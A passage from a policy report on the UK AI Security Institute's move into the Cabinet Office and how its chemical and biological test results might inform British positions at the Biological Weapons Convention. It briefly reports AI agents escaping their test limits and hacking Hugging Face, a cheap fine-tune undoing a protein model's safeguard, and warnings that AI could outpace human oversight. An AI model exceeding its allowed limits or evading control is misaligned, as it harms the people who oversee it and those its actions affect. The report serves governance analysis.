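The best evidence of the institute's access to Burnham is a four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent him on Sunday 29 November. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

The directors told Burnham that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could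 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They had seen no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The Straits Times attributed to the institute the widely reported statement that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after he finishes reading the directors' passage, which was worded more cautiously.

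Burnham read out nothing about biological or chemical weapons, and the passage on safety techniques was not specifically about them. His closest remark was that developers should keep their models away from "bad actors". The general warning still has some bearing on weapons, because a company that cannot reliably control a powerful model cannot rely on it to refuse a request for help with a pathogen.

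The letter reached the Prime Minister and then MPs within about a day, which is very fast for advice from a research body. It probably strengthened a change of policy that was already under way. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. He told MPs that his statement drew on those conversations as well as on the institute.

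The institute now has a part in that policy. It will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This diplomatic role concerns AI safety in general, and a standard for testing whether people can control a model would not by itself give treaty members any information about weapons.

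### The Cabinet committee on AI

On the same day, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. The Prime Minister's Office described the committee's purpose broadly, as making the most of AI's opportunities while managing it safely, and did not list its members.

The committee could settle who sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which DSIT had left to four other departments. If the institute found that a new model greatly helped novices with a dangerous procedure, the committee could decide which department should respond and what would count as serious enough to act on. Whether it does this will depend on its membership and how much time it spends on growth. A committee without the Foreign Secretary or the Defence Secretary would be poorly placed to deal with weapons.

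### What the Cabinet Office already ran

The Cabinet Office already coordinated much of the government's work on the risks the institute measures. Its national-security staff support the National Security Council, where senior ministers discuss threats. The department also housed the Joint Intelligence Organisation, whose analysts use secret and public material to write assessments for ministers.

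The department compiles the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies Britain might face. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and score its likelihood and impact. For a deliberate attack, they judge likelihood from attackers' intentions and capabilities and how vulnerable the targets are. The institute's results are evidence of what attackers can do, so they could raise or lower a likelihood score.

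A higher score can change what emergency planners prepare for, so this is a practical use for an uplift result. But the Cabinet Office assesses each risk with a lead department, which is the Home Office for a chemical or biological terrorist attack. The institute still needs to persuade the Home Office, as it would have when it was in DSIT.

The Biological Security Strategy, which the Cabinet Office published in June 2023, is the closest match for the institute's work. It covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and aims to make Britain resilient to all of them by 2030. Its four parts are understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats. Individual departments are responsible for particular outcomes, and a Cabinet Office unit coordinates the strategy as a whole.

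Before the move, the institute contributed to this strategy through its Trends Report, which counted towards DSIT's outcome on responsible innovation. Another department now has to take over that outcome. It might be the Cabinet Office, because it has the institute, or the business department, because it has science policy. The Cabinet Office did not say which in its fact sheet. If the business department takes it over, the institute's formal place in the strategy will be under the outcome of a department other than its own.

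The move brings the institute closer to the people who coordinate biological security, but not to those who do the same for chemical weapons. The strategy does not cover chemical weapons, and the Home Office leads on chemical terrorism. The institute had already published less evidence on chemical risks than on biological ones.

### Whether the institute feeds this work more directly

The institute can now contribute more easily. Its directors work in the same department as the officials who coordinate the strategy and compile the register, so they can settle disagreements through that department's senior managers. Before the move, DSIT would have had to negotiate with another department.

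The public evidence does not yet show that this has happened in biology. The clearest sign of biosecurity and AI policy coming together in the Cabinet Office is its launch of the AI Biosecurity Lab in October, but the institute was not a named member. No published account describes an institute result changing a risk register score or an action in the strategy since July, though some of this work is secret.

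The move was also a smaller change than the switch of department suggests, because a Cabinet Office minister had already publicly cited one of the institute's findings while it was still in DSIT. On 15 April 2026, three months before the move, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, warned business leaders about the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). According to the law firm Wiggin, they cited the institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

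That case concerned cyberattack, where ministers had an urgent reason to warn businesses. A biological result might have reached ministers more slowly, since fewer people could see it and there would be no public letter to write. Even so, the case shows that the institute's location in another department was not a serious barrier when ministers wanted the information.

### The case for being close to the Prime Minister

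The history of the Government Digital Service is the best argument for placing the institute at the centre of government. Ball attributed much of the service's early success after 2011 to the Cabinet Office, whose influence helped the service push reluctant departments to change their online services. The institute needs similar help to get the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence to act on its findings. DSIT was a young department with limited influence over either.

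Being close to the centre of government also helps the institute act quickly. Companies release new models every few months, and a finding can be out of date before several departments have agreed on what it means. The AI Security Institute promised "direct lines to No. 10" in its summer advertisement for a chemical and biological researcher, though it already had a direct line through Leung before the move.

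The drawback is that a Prime Minister's priorities can change, and the institute could lose out when they do. Burnham began with the cost of living, regional government and social care, and few of his early priorities seemed to involve technology. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a more dangerous international environment. The Straits Times reported that by November he was telling MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July, a change that benefited the institute.

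### Warnings about disruption

Most critics objected more to the break-up of DSIT than to the institute's new home. The Institute for Government, for example, warned about lost focus. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). Civil Service World's *Digital disruption* (2026), a commentary on digital public services, called the decision "baffling".

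Ball reported that a consultant who works closely with the government had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, said that people working on technology policy would have to deal with three times as many officials as before. But Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, said that DSIT had also suffered from low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress.

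The institute itself has shown one small sign of disruption. In July, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet it, and the request went unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee complained to de Zoete on 7 September. The reorganisation may have caused the delay, but the institute was also changing directors, and the delay fell over the summer.

Scattered responsibility probably affects the institute less than it affects AI policy as a whole, because the institute moved in one piece. It could still have trouble getting money and computing power, because both came through DSIT's role in science, which the business department has taken over. The Budget provided another £500 million for purposes including cyber defence, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools and hospitals, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to the institute.

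### The dispute over a basis in law

No Act of Parliament created the institute, so Burnham could move it by announcement. A later Prime Minister could move it again, shrink it or close it in the same way. MI5 also had no statutory basis for its first 80 years, until Parliament gave it one in 1989.

People who call for legislation want different things. Parliament could make the institute a permanent body with fixed duties and some protection from ministers. It could give the institute the power to demand access to models, whichever department it belongs to. Or it could leave the institute as it is and put duties on the companies, such as reporting dangerous incidents.

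Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for regulation was largely hypothetical then, but that Mythos's discovery of thousands of security vulnerabilities has since made it real. In September, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

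The institute's access to models is the most pressing part of the dispute. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. If the report is right, being in the Cabinet Office was not enough to get the institute access to the model, and without access it could not have measured the model's chemical or biological uplift for itself, however good its relations with Dstl or MI5.

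Ministers have preferred cooperation, and there are reasonable arguments for it. The leading companies are mostly American, and Britain would struggle to enforce a power to inspect models they have not released there. Companies may also tell a research partner more than they would tell a regulator that could fine them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but thought it was on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

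The argument from goodwill is weaker if a company can withdraw its cooperation over its newest model. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute without giving it legal powers, told The New York Times that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework", but a voluntary system lets them decide when anyone else can test their models.

Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports having experts inside government, but the 1833 inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and the institute has no equivalent right to enter an AI company. On 30 November, Burnham still described its evaluations as an offer to companies.

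A law could help by settling who may see the results of chemical and biological work, for example by letting the institute share a finding about weapons with other departments without first asking the company. It could also protect the institute's right to publish findings that embarrass ministers. Burnham asked for the November letter to be made public because it supported what he wanted to say, but a future Prime Minister might prefer to keep such a letter private.

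### Before and after the move

The transfer is an obvious but poor test of whether the host department matters. The table compares the institute's position during its last months in DSIT and at the end of November.

| | In DSIT, early 2026 | In the Cabinet Office, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| AI minister | Narayan, as a junior minister | Narayan, attending Cabinet |
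| Director | Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ | Henry de Zoete, from technology policy and business |
| Leung's roles | Prime Minister's adviser and chief technology officer | Vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce |
| Finding used publicly by senior ministers | Mythos test, on cyberattack | Directors' letter, on control of AI |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

Much else changed around the time of the move. Burnham promoted Narayan, which he could have done with the institute still in DSIT. Britain's G20 presidency would have made AI standards a concern for Downing Street whichever department hosted the institute. AI models also became much more capable, and the Hugging Face incident happened in the same month as the move. According to Byrne, Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous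 six months combined. Any Prime Minister would probably have wanted to hear from the institute that month.

Earlier history also counts against the move having a large effect, because Hogarth could already report to Sunak, an interested Prime Minister, from inside DSIT. The institute's access to the top of government seems to have depended more on the Prime Minister's interest than on which department it was in. Being in the Cabinet Office may matter more when that interest fades, since officials would still share papers and meetings, but this is untested because the institute's four months there have been under an increasingly worried Prime Minister.

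The next progress report on the Biological Security Strategy should show more clearly whether the move to the Cabinet Office made a difference. It would be stronger evidence of a difference if the government made the institute responsible for an outcome, or described a test that changed what another department did. If the progress report only lists another of the institute's publications, the arrangement would look much like the one under DSIT.

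## The Foreign Office and the route from a test result to a UK position

The officials who write Britain's positions on biological and chemical weapons work in a joint unit, the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre (CPACC). They have begun to brief other countries on the risks of AI, while the AI Security Institute has its own agreements with foreign governments. The main public documents about the two bodies don't record any joint work. A test result could still affect what a British delegate says, but companies, security officials, diplomats and ministers would each have a chance to stop it from reaching the delegate.

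### The arms-control unit

The government promised CPACC in its 2015 defence review, along with six other new units. According to the UK government's *Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre*, CPACC drew its staff from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, and the departments then responsible for trade and for business and energy. Its offices are in the Ministry of Defence, but applicants to its project fund write to a Foreign Office address. The UK government's *Counter Proliferation Programme guidance* for 2026–27 still uses the name, advising applicants to consult CPACC's policy leads.

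Two of CPACC's four founding departments no longer exist, and their successors presumably supply staff instead. One was the business and energy department, which the government split up in February 2023. DSIT, the institute's first home, inherited its science work, but the chemical weapons work went to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. That department's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority* describes how it took responsibility for carrying out the treaty in Britain, which includes monitoring the use of certain toxic chemicals.

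CPACC seems to be small. The Ministry of Defence had nine officials there in 2018 and ten in each of the next two years, according to *Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre* (Goldie, 2020). In December 2021 the ministry counted five officials working on nuclear disarmament and counter-proliferation, which may be a narrower category. Neither count includes the Foreign Office's own staff. An undated contact list from the UN Office at Geneva includes a head of CPACC's Chemical and Biological Weapons Section.

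The 2021 answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, also gives an example of strong research support for diplomats. Another 44 officials in the defence nuclear bodies were working on research that included how to verify arms control. On chemical and biological weapons, CPACC can turn to Dstl, but Dstl does not have the institute's early access to AI models.

### How officials agree a position

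The government publishes little about how CPACC clears a position for a treaty meeting. In ordinary Whitehall practice, the lead unit writes a draft and sends it to every department with an interest. Scientists check the facts, lawyers compare the draft with the treaty, and diplomats in Geneva or The Hague advise on what other delegations will accept. If departments disagree, or the position would commit Britain to something new, ministers decide. The delegation then receives instructions on what to propose, what it can accept and what to oppose.

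Officials often deliver the UK's statements themselves. Stephen Lillie, director for defence and international security, spoke for the UK at the BWC's 2022 review conference (*Ninth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*). Andrea Pareja, disarmament attaché, addressed a UN General Assembly committee (*Thematic Debate on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2025). Officials probably settle most routine wording too, so a test result could affect a statement simply because the person drafting it had read the result.

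A draft containing a finding about AI would interest more departments than most drafts do. The Home Office would look at what the finding implied about terrorism, and Dstl might question whether the laboratory task was realistic. The business department might worry about upsetting AI companies whose investment it wants for Britain. Any of them could ask for the finding to be cut, and the easiest way to settle a late disagreement is often to replace a precise claim with a vague one.

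### What the public documents record

The UK government's progress report on the Biological Security Strategy, published a week before DSIT was broken up, covers the two bodies under separate outcomes. The institute appears under DSIT's outcome on responsible innovation, while CPACC leads the outcome on preventing states and others from acquiring biological weapons. Under CPACC's outcome, the government reported that it had presented papers on AI risks and on monitoring disease to the Australia Group, but it did not give the source of the evidence on AI.

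The Australia Group is an informal body of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. At its June 2026 meeting in Paris, technical experts discussed AI among other new technologies, and members noted its benefits and risks, according to the Australia Group (2026). If CPACC has already used the institute's results abroad, it may well have done so in the UK's paper on AI, but the paper could instead be based on published research from elsewhere.

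In a ministerial answer in January 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Narayan named the Foreign Office among the four departments that manage weapons risks from AI. He added that the institute's research "supports other government departments" in acting on evidence. This suggests that the institute supports the Foreign Office, but he did not say so directly or mention CPACC.

Other references are weaker. The February 2025 statement on UK Parliament's website promised a partnership with the "national security community", which may or may not include arms-control staff. In *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Doughty, 2024), a Foreign Office minister answered a question about the institute's partner in AI security research, but that laboratory's initial money was mainly for cyber defence, so the answer has little to do with treaties. CBW Events, an archive on chemical and biological weapons,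 keeps an incomplete catalogue of British documents on the BWC. None of the 25 most recent titles mentions the institute, though the documents could still mention it in a footnote.

The public basis for the link is therefore limited to general statements about supporting other departments. The two bodies may still talk regularly. Senior officials from across government meet every quarter to discuss the Biological Security Strategy, and a briefing on a new model could easily take place there or by telephone without a public announcement.

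### The institute's agreements abroad

The institute's relations with foreign AI bodies are much better documented. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists several:

- Its 2024 agreement with the American institute covers joint testing, shared research and access to models, and exchanges of expert staff. The two bodies tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release later that year, and assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.
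- It began a research partnership with France's national computing institute, Inria, in February 2024.
- It agreed to work with Australia's new AI Safety Institute in May 2026.
- It published a joint statement by the UK and Germany on AI safety and security in June 2026.
- It belongs to an international network on measuring and evaluating AI, which met in Seoul in July 2026.

Ministers treat this as a kind of foreign policy. Baroness Lloyd told peers in June 2026 that Britain was well placed to lead through the institute, "working with allies to share expertise", according to Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces parliamentary debates. But the institute's partners are mostly technical bodies, whose staff do not normally represent their countries at treaty meetings.

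Under the agreement with Australia, the two countries' institutes will share information about emerging AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). But Australia's industry department published the overview, while its foreign ministry runs the Australia Group's secretariat. A British finding sent to the Australian institute would still have to pass from one department to another before it reached the people who deal with weapons, as it would in London.

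The AI Security Institute wants its research to have international effects. One of the three main purposes in its research agenda is to turn findings into standards and good practice that governments and AI companies can adopt. A company can use a standard for testing a model, but a treaty delegate needs to know what the test implies for laws, inspections or scientific reviews.

The United States has brought arms control and AI testing closer together in at least one programme. In June 2026 the US Department of State (2026) invited bids for projects to evaluate the misuse risks of chemical and biological AI models and develop safeguards. The department's arms-control bureau is running the competition, so its staff should receive findings from the work they fund. In the UK, CPACC manages what the government's *Counter Proliferation Programme guidance 2025 to 2026* (2024) described as its only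 dedicated counter-proliferation fund. A similar British project would fit the fund's broad aim of strengthening international action against the spread of weapons.

### Six steps from a test to a position

For the institute's work to support a public UK position, six things have to happen:

1. The result must bear on something the treaty's members are discussing.
2. The AI company's agreement must allow the government to use it.
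3. Any secret parts must be removed or declassified.
4. Publishing it must not create an information hazard.
5. Arms-control staff must receive it and understand it.
6. Ministers must be willing to rely on it.

These steps can happen in a different order. A diplomat might ask the institute for a particular test, in which case relevance comes first. A diplomat might also find a published result after others have finished using it.

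Article XII of the BWC requires reviews of the treaty to consider new science, so it is easy to show that a test result is relevant in broad terms. But CBW Events warned in 2024, using AI as its example, that identifying a development is not enough because delegates also need to understand its implications. A result about novices is mainly relevant to each member's duty to stop people on its territory from making weapons, and is much less useful for judging whether a government is cheating. Most of the institute's results are on biology, so they are of little use to a meeting about chemical weapons.

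The company's agreement is harder to assess because permission to test a model is not permission to publish the result, and neither necessarily covers passing it to another department. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A company might reasonably fear that a leaked weakness would help competitors or attackers, and could offer less access next time.

Agreement is possible in some cases. The institute has published cyber results for named models, and The New York Times reported that its findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. Companies may be less willing to accept a headline linking their product to anthrax. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 partly avoid this problem, because the institute can test them without the developer's cooperation. They are usually some months behind the best closed models, but that lag is acceptable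 for a treaty meeting that takes years to reach agreement.

A test result's classification depends on what went into the test. If the institute wrote its questions from textbooks, the score may not be secret. If Dstl or MI5 supplied sensitive facts, the body that owns them normally has to agree before anyone releases a result that might reveal them. Officials can often publish a conclusion while protecting the method. They can also clear secret material for particular allies without declassifying it.

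The government has done something similar with evidence about an actual poisoning. With Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands, it concluded from biological samples that Russia had killed Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine, and it then presented the findings to the BWC and the OPCW. The case shows that sensitive technical evidence can reach both treaty bodies when ministers want it to. But ministers had a stronger motive than they would with an AI test, because they were accusing another state of breaking the law.

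A test built entirely from public sources can be unclassified and still be an information hazard, because it may help someone make a weapon, for instance by showing which published method works. The institute has reason to be strict about such hazards, but it still publishes some uncomfortable results. In October it reported that about $80 of further training could undo one safeguard on a protein model. It must have judged that developers would gain more from knowing this than attackers would.

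The evidence on the fifth step is indirect. CPACC's officials have written about AI for the Australia Group, and the UK has sent BWC members an informal paper on scientific advances since 1975. The officials can evidently handle the subject, but whether they receive unpublished test results is unknown. They would also need someone to explain the statistics, since a diplomat could easily misreport "4.7 times the odds" as "4.7 times as likely", and a hostile delegation with a competent scientist would notice the error.

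Ministers have been willing to cite the institute. Kendall and Jarvis used its finding on Mythos to warn businesses, and Burnham read parts of its directors' letter to MPs. Both cases concerned cyberattack or control of AI, and the audience was British. Ministers and diplomats have tended to speak in more general terms about weapons. The UK's ambassador to the UN, Barbara Woodward, warned the Security Council that advances in AI and engineering biology could compound each other's risks. Pareja raised terrorists' interest in weapons of mass destruction but did not mention AI.

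A British diplomat can say that AI creates new risks without the AI Security Institute's help, and few delegations will object. Citing a figure from the institute's tests invites questions about the method, which the UK might not be able to answer in public. Some countries might also see the finding as an excuse to restrict their access to biotechnology, which members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to share for peaceful purposes. Ministers would have to believe that citing the figure would win over more delegations than it annoyed. They are most likely to believe this when the UK is asking for something specific, such as a scientific review that starts with AI.

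### What the novice study could contribute

The institute's study of novices is a good test case. It found that novices with a model's help had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible virology plan. The table sorts the evidence by the widest audience that could sensibly receive it. This sorting is a judgement, because the government has not published rules for this kind of material.

| Evidence | Widest suitable audience | Main reason |
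|---|---|---|
| The 4.7 figure and its margin of error | Public working paper | The institute has already published it |
| Number of participants and success rate in each group | Public working paper, if the institute releases them | Little hazard, and delegates need them to judge the size of the effect |
| Names of the models | Closed briefing, unless the companies agree to publication | Commercial harm, and attackers would learn which model to choose |
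| How closely the procedure resembles weapons work | Closed briefing | The comparison may rely on secret knowledge |
| Which parts of the plan the models improved most | Closed briefing, in outline only | It would show an attacker where a model helps |
| Unpublished results for newer models | Closed briefing | Companies may not have fixed the weaknesses |
| Participants' plans, models' answers and the marking scheme | Neither | Together they could serve as instructions |
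| Prompts that get past a model's safeguards | Neither | The company needs them, but diplomats do not |

The working paper could therefore say that, in a British study, access to advanced AI models substantially improved novices' ability to write a workable laboratory plan, but that the study did not test whether they could carry it out. It should probably also mention the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit from models on a set of real laboratory tasks, because another delegation would likely raise it anyway. The paper could then propose that the treaty's scientific advisers examine both kinds of evidence, a modest request that the published results can support.

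A closed briefing would be more useful for deciding how worried to be. The UK already briefs NATO, the G7 and its Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on biological security, including its view of the threats, and has set up a G7 working group on biological weapons. Officials could probably tell the Five Eyes more than they could tell the Australia Group, because every additional government increases the chance of a leak. Diplomats would need only the result. An allied laboratory that wanted to repeat the study would need the tasks themselves, which scientists could arrange to share separately through secure channels.

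The institute has published the 4.7 figure, so it has already been cleared by the company, the officials who decide classification and whoever checks for information hazards. Any British delegate could have cited it since December 2025, so secrecy would be a poor explanation if the UK does not use it. It is more likely that nobody in CPACC thought it relevant, that staff there doubted it would persuade anyone, or that the institute gave too little detail for them to defend it.

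### Influence that leaves no trace

Citing a finding in public is harder than using it to influence a position privately. For the latter, the institute only needs permission to share the result with the right officials, and those officials need to think it matters. They can read it at its original classification, without making it safe for publication, and ministers may never see it unless the position changes significantly.

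If the institute told CPACC that a new model had made novices much better at a difficult procedure, CPACC might instruct the UK delegation to push harder for an early scientific review of AI. The delegate would then make a general case for keeping up with technology, and might sincerely believe that this was the whole reason for the request. But an official who had read the Trends Report or a newspaper could have given the same instruction, and an outside observer could not tell what had prompted it.

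The effect of a reassuring result would be even harder to trace. If the institute found that models gave little practical help with nerve agents, British officials might drop a proposal before anyone else had heard of it. Historians would need the internal papers to know that the test had affected the decision.

This makes the lack of citations a poor measure of the institute's influence. It doesn't make private influence likely, since there would also be no citations if CPACC and the institute had never spoken. Better evidence would be a ministerial answer confirming regular briefings, an official posted from one body to the other, or a working paper that credited the institute's scientists. A parliamentary committee could ask about the first two without asking for secret information.

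### What the host department can ease

The Cabinet Office can help most with the fifth step. It coordinates the Biological Security Strategy, and its National Security Secretariat has a policy unit for chemical, biological and radiological security, according to Jobsgopublic's *Head of Strategy, Policy and Partnerships*, an undated job advertisement. The unit, which unlike the strategy also covers chemistry, could introduce the institute's testers to CPACC or make briefings before major treaty meetings routine. DSIT could have arranged such briefings too, but it would have had to ask favours of the departments responsible for the subject.

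Being in the Cabinet Office may also help the institute with the sixth step. If its directors think ministers should rely on a result, they have a shorter route to the Prime Minister, and Burnham's new committee on AI could settle a dispute between departments. The Foreign Secretary would still have to want the result in a UK statement. For declassification, the Cabinet Office can provide secure systems and bring the owners of secret material together, but it usually cannot overrule an intelligence agency's concern for its sources just to give a diplomat stronger wording.

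The remaining steps depend little on which department hosts the institute. The Cabinet Office cannot make a biology result relevant to a chemical weapons meeting or make a dangerous protocol safe to publish. It has no legal power to make a company share or publish its results, and a company might become more cautious if it thought a finding would be shared more widely within the national-security system.

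There is no public sign yet that the move has brought the institute and CPACC closer. When the Cabinet Office launched its AI biosecurity initiative in October 2026, it named health, farming and defence bodies as partners but not the Foreign Office. The next BWC review conference is due in 2027, and the government has promised a second Trends Report with further evidence on biology by July of that year. The Cabinet Office could ask CPACC now what it would need from that report, while the institute has time to act on the answer. A diplomat might ask for the success rates behind the 4.7 figure, or for a comparable study in chemistry.

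## AI findings at Biological Weapons Convention meetings

The UK's best opportunity to show other governments the institute's findings on biology is probably the next review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), due in 2027. Members last held one in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they have not held a full review of the science since chatbots came into wide use. They have since discussed AI mostly in a working group that the 2022 conference set up. That group is due to hold its tenth and last session in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

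### The working group's final week

*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists Russia's 2022 accusations against the United States and Ukraine among the events that brought members back to discussing verification, or ways to check that states obey the treaty. The conference gave the working group seven topics, including verification, national laws, and science and technology. It also asked the group to recommend two permanent mechanisms. One would review scientific developments and advise members. The other, which matters more to many developing countries, would help members cooperate on peaceful biology.

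The conference had urged the group to finish before the end of 2025. The group missed that date, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded, and an extra session in February 2026 made only modest progress. By late August, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

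The draft is further from completion than that percentage suggests. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had set aside two of the hardest questions: when the new bodies would need consensus, and what powers the annual meeting would have over them. The agreed text could also still change. Formal agreement to a paragraph lapses if members reject the whole report, and on the first day in August several delegations reopened wording they had accepted informally.

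Most delegations support the draft's general direction. Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions, and a week before the August session they said they would cooperate more fully in several forums, including this one. The United States also held out on some points, such as whether donors outside the membership could fund cooperation.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, confirms the session's December dates on its website. The annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and should set the dates of the review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he remained optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

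### Where AI could enter the treaty's work

The proposed science mechanism is the most natural place for AI findings. Under the draft, a Review Group open to all members would work with a smaller Reporting Committee of experts. The Review Group would report every year, and each review conference would receive a compilation of the previous five years' reports. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects.

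A scientific advisory body for the convention would probably take up AI early. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, held a trial meeting of such a body in Trieste and chose AI as the topic. The 38 participants included experts from all five UN regional groups and called for continuous review of AI trends, according to the partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

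The UK could nominate a scientist from the AI Security Institute for the real mechanism. Experts would serve as individuals rather than government representatives, and would have to declare conflicts of interest. A scientist from the institute would presumably have to declare that the institute depends on AI companies for access to their models. Delegations have not agreed what should happen to an expert who fails to declare an interest.

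Meyer told delegates in August that they might need a way for the 2027 conference to put the group's decisions into effect immediately. If the conference only began another round of preparation, members would have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to implement them. A review of AI under the mechanism would then start ten years after ChatGPT's release.

The annual meetings are a weaker venue. In December 2025, Russia raised procedural objections for the third year running, and the meeting opened and closed in one day without discussing any substantive issues. Members submitted in writing the statements they would have read aloud, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

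The draft's paragraph on voluntary codes of conduct for scientists could also cover AI. In January 2026, an expert on a panel at the UN's disarmament research institute noted that existing guidelines are mainly for people who work at laboratory benches, and wanted the paragraph to also cover professionals in AI and computational biology (UNIDIR, 2026). The AI Security Institute's results could support that change, but countries might not easily agree on it. In August the United States proposed deleting the draft's reference to one existing code, the Tianjin guidelines, while China said it had already accepted weaker wording than it wanted.

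The United States is more interested in AI as a way to enforce the treaty. It has asked countries to join an initiative it leads on using AI for verification, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The United States held side events on the subject in December 2025 and, with Germany, in August 2026. In a separate study, SIPRI (2026) suggested that AI could help with oversight of laboratories, export controls and the reports members make to each other.

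The institute's published work in biology measures how AI could help someone misuse biology, not whether AI can detect a weapons programme. Its experience in finding how models fail would still be useful. If a monitoring tool examined the records of 10,000 innocent laboratories and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, it would produce 100 false alarms. States in the treaty already accuse each other of running secret programmes, so they should know a tool's error rate before they rely on it.

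### British papers and briefings since 2023

British papers have been influential in these discussions. BWPP's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023) reports that AI was the technology from outside biology that delegates mentioned most during three days of discussion on scientific developments in August 2023. One of the three papers they referred to most often was a British paper giving examples of scientific advances. Another British paper, on how to design the review mechanism, was among the three most cited on that subject, along with papers from Russia and Iran (BWPP).

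Neither could have cited the AI Security Institute, which opened only that November. The table lists the main British documents of the period and what the institute had published by then.

| Date | UK document | Institute's published results on biology |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Examples of scientific advances | None, as the institute did not exist |
| August 2023 | Elements of a science review process | None |
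| August 2023 | The UK Biological Security Strategy | None |
| November 2023 | Building confidence that states comply | None, as the institute was weeks old |
| August 2024 | Scientific advances "worthy of review" | Tests of five models, from May 2024 |
| December 2025 | One-page statement to the annual meeting | The same tests, with the Trends Report published that month |

None of these documents has AI or the institute in its title. The titles come from UNODA's lists of papers for the August 2023 and August 2024 sessions, and from CBW Events' catalogue of British documents, which runs to December 2025 and has gaps. The UK government submitted the working papers in its own name, without naming an official.

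A paper on scientific advances might still discuss AI. The August 2024 paper is the most likely to cite the institute, but its title doesn't show whether it does. The CBW Events catalogue *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties* lists no British paper for 2026. When the August session opened, members had submitted only one working paper for it, by Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

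The published programmes of side events for the August 2024, December 2024 and August 2026 sessions list no speaker from the institute either. Side events are briefings that governments and outside groups hold around the main meetings, usually at lunchtime. Institute staff could still have attended as members of the British delegation or briefed diplomats in private.

On 20 August 2026, according to the programme, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory briefed delegates for 45 minutes on what current AI systems can and cannot do that affects biological risk. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, organised the event, according to UNODA. The AI Security Institute, which tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, did not brief delegates, at least publicly.

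### What measured evidence would add

Delegates have mostly discussed AI in general terms. In 2023 they said it could help find cheaper ways to develop medicines and to make pathogens more infectious or harder to treat. Meyer opened the August 2026 session by mentioning reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. These are real possibilities, but delegates cannot learn from them how much a model helps, whom it helps, or with which part of the work.

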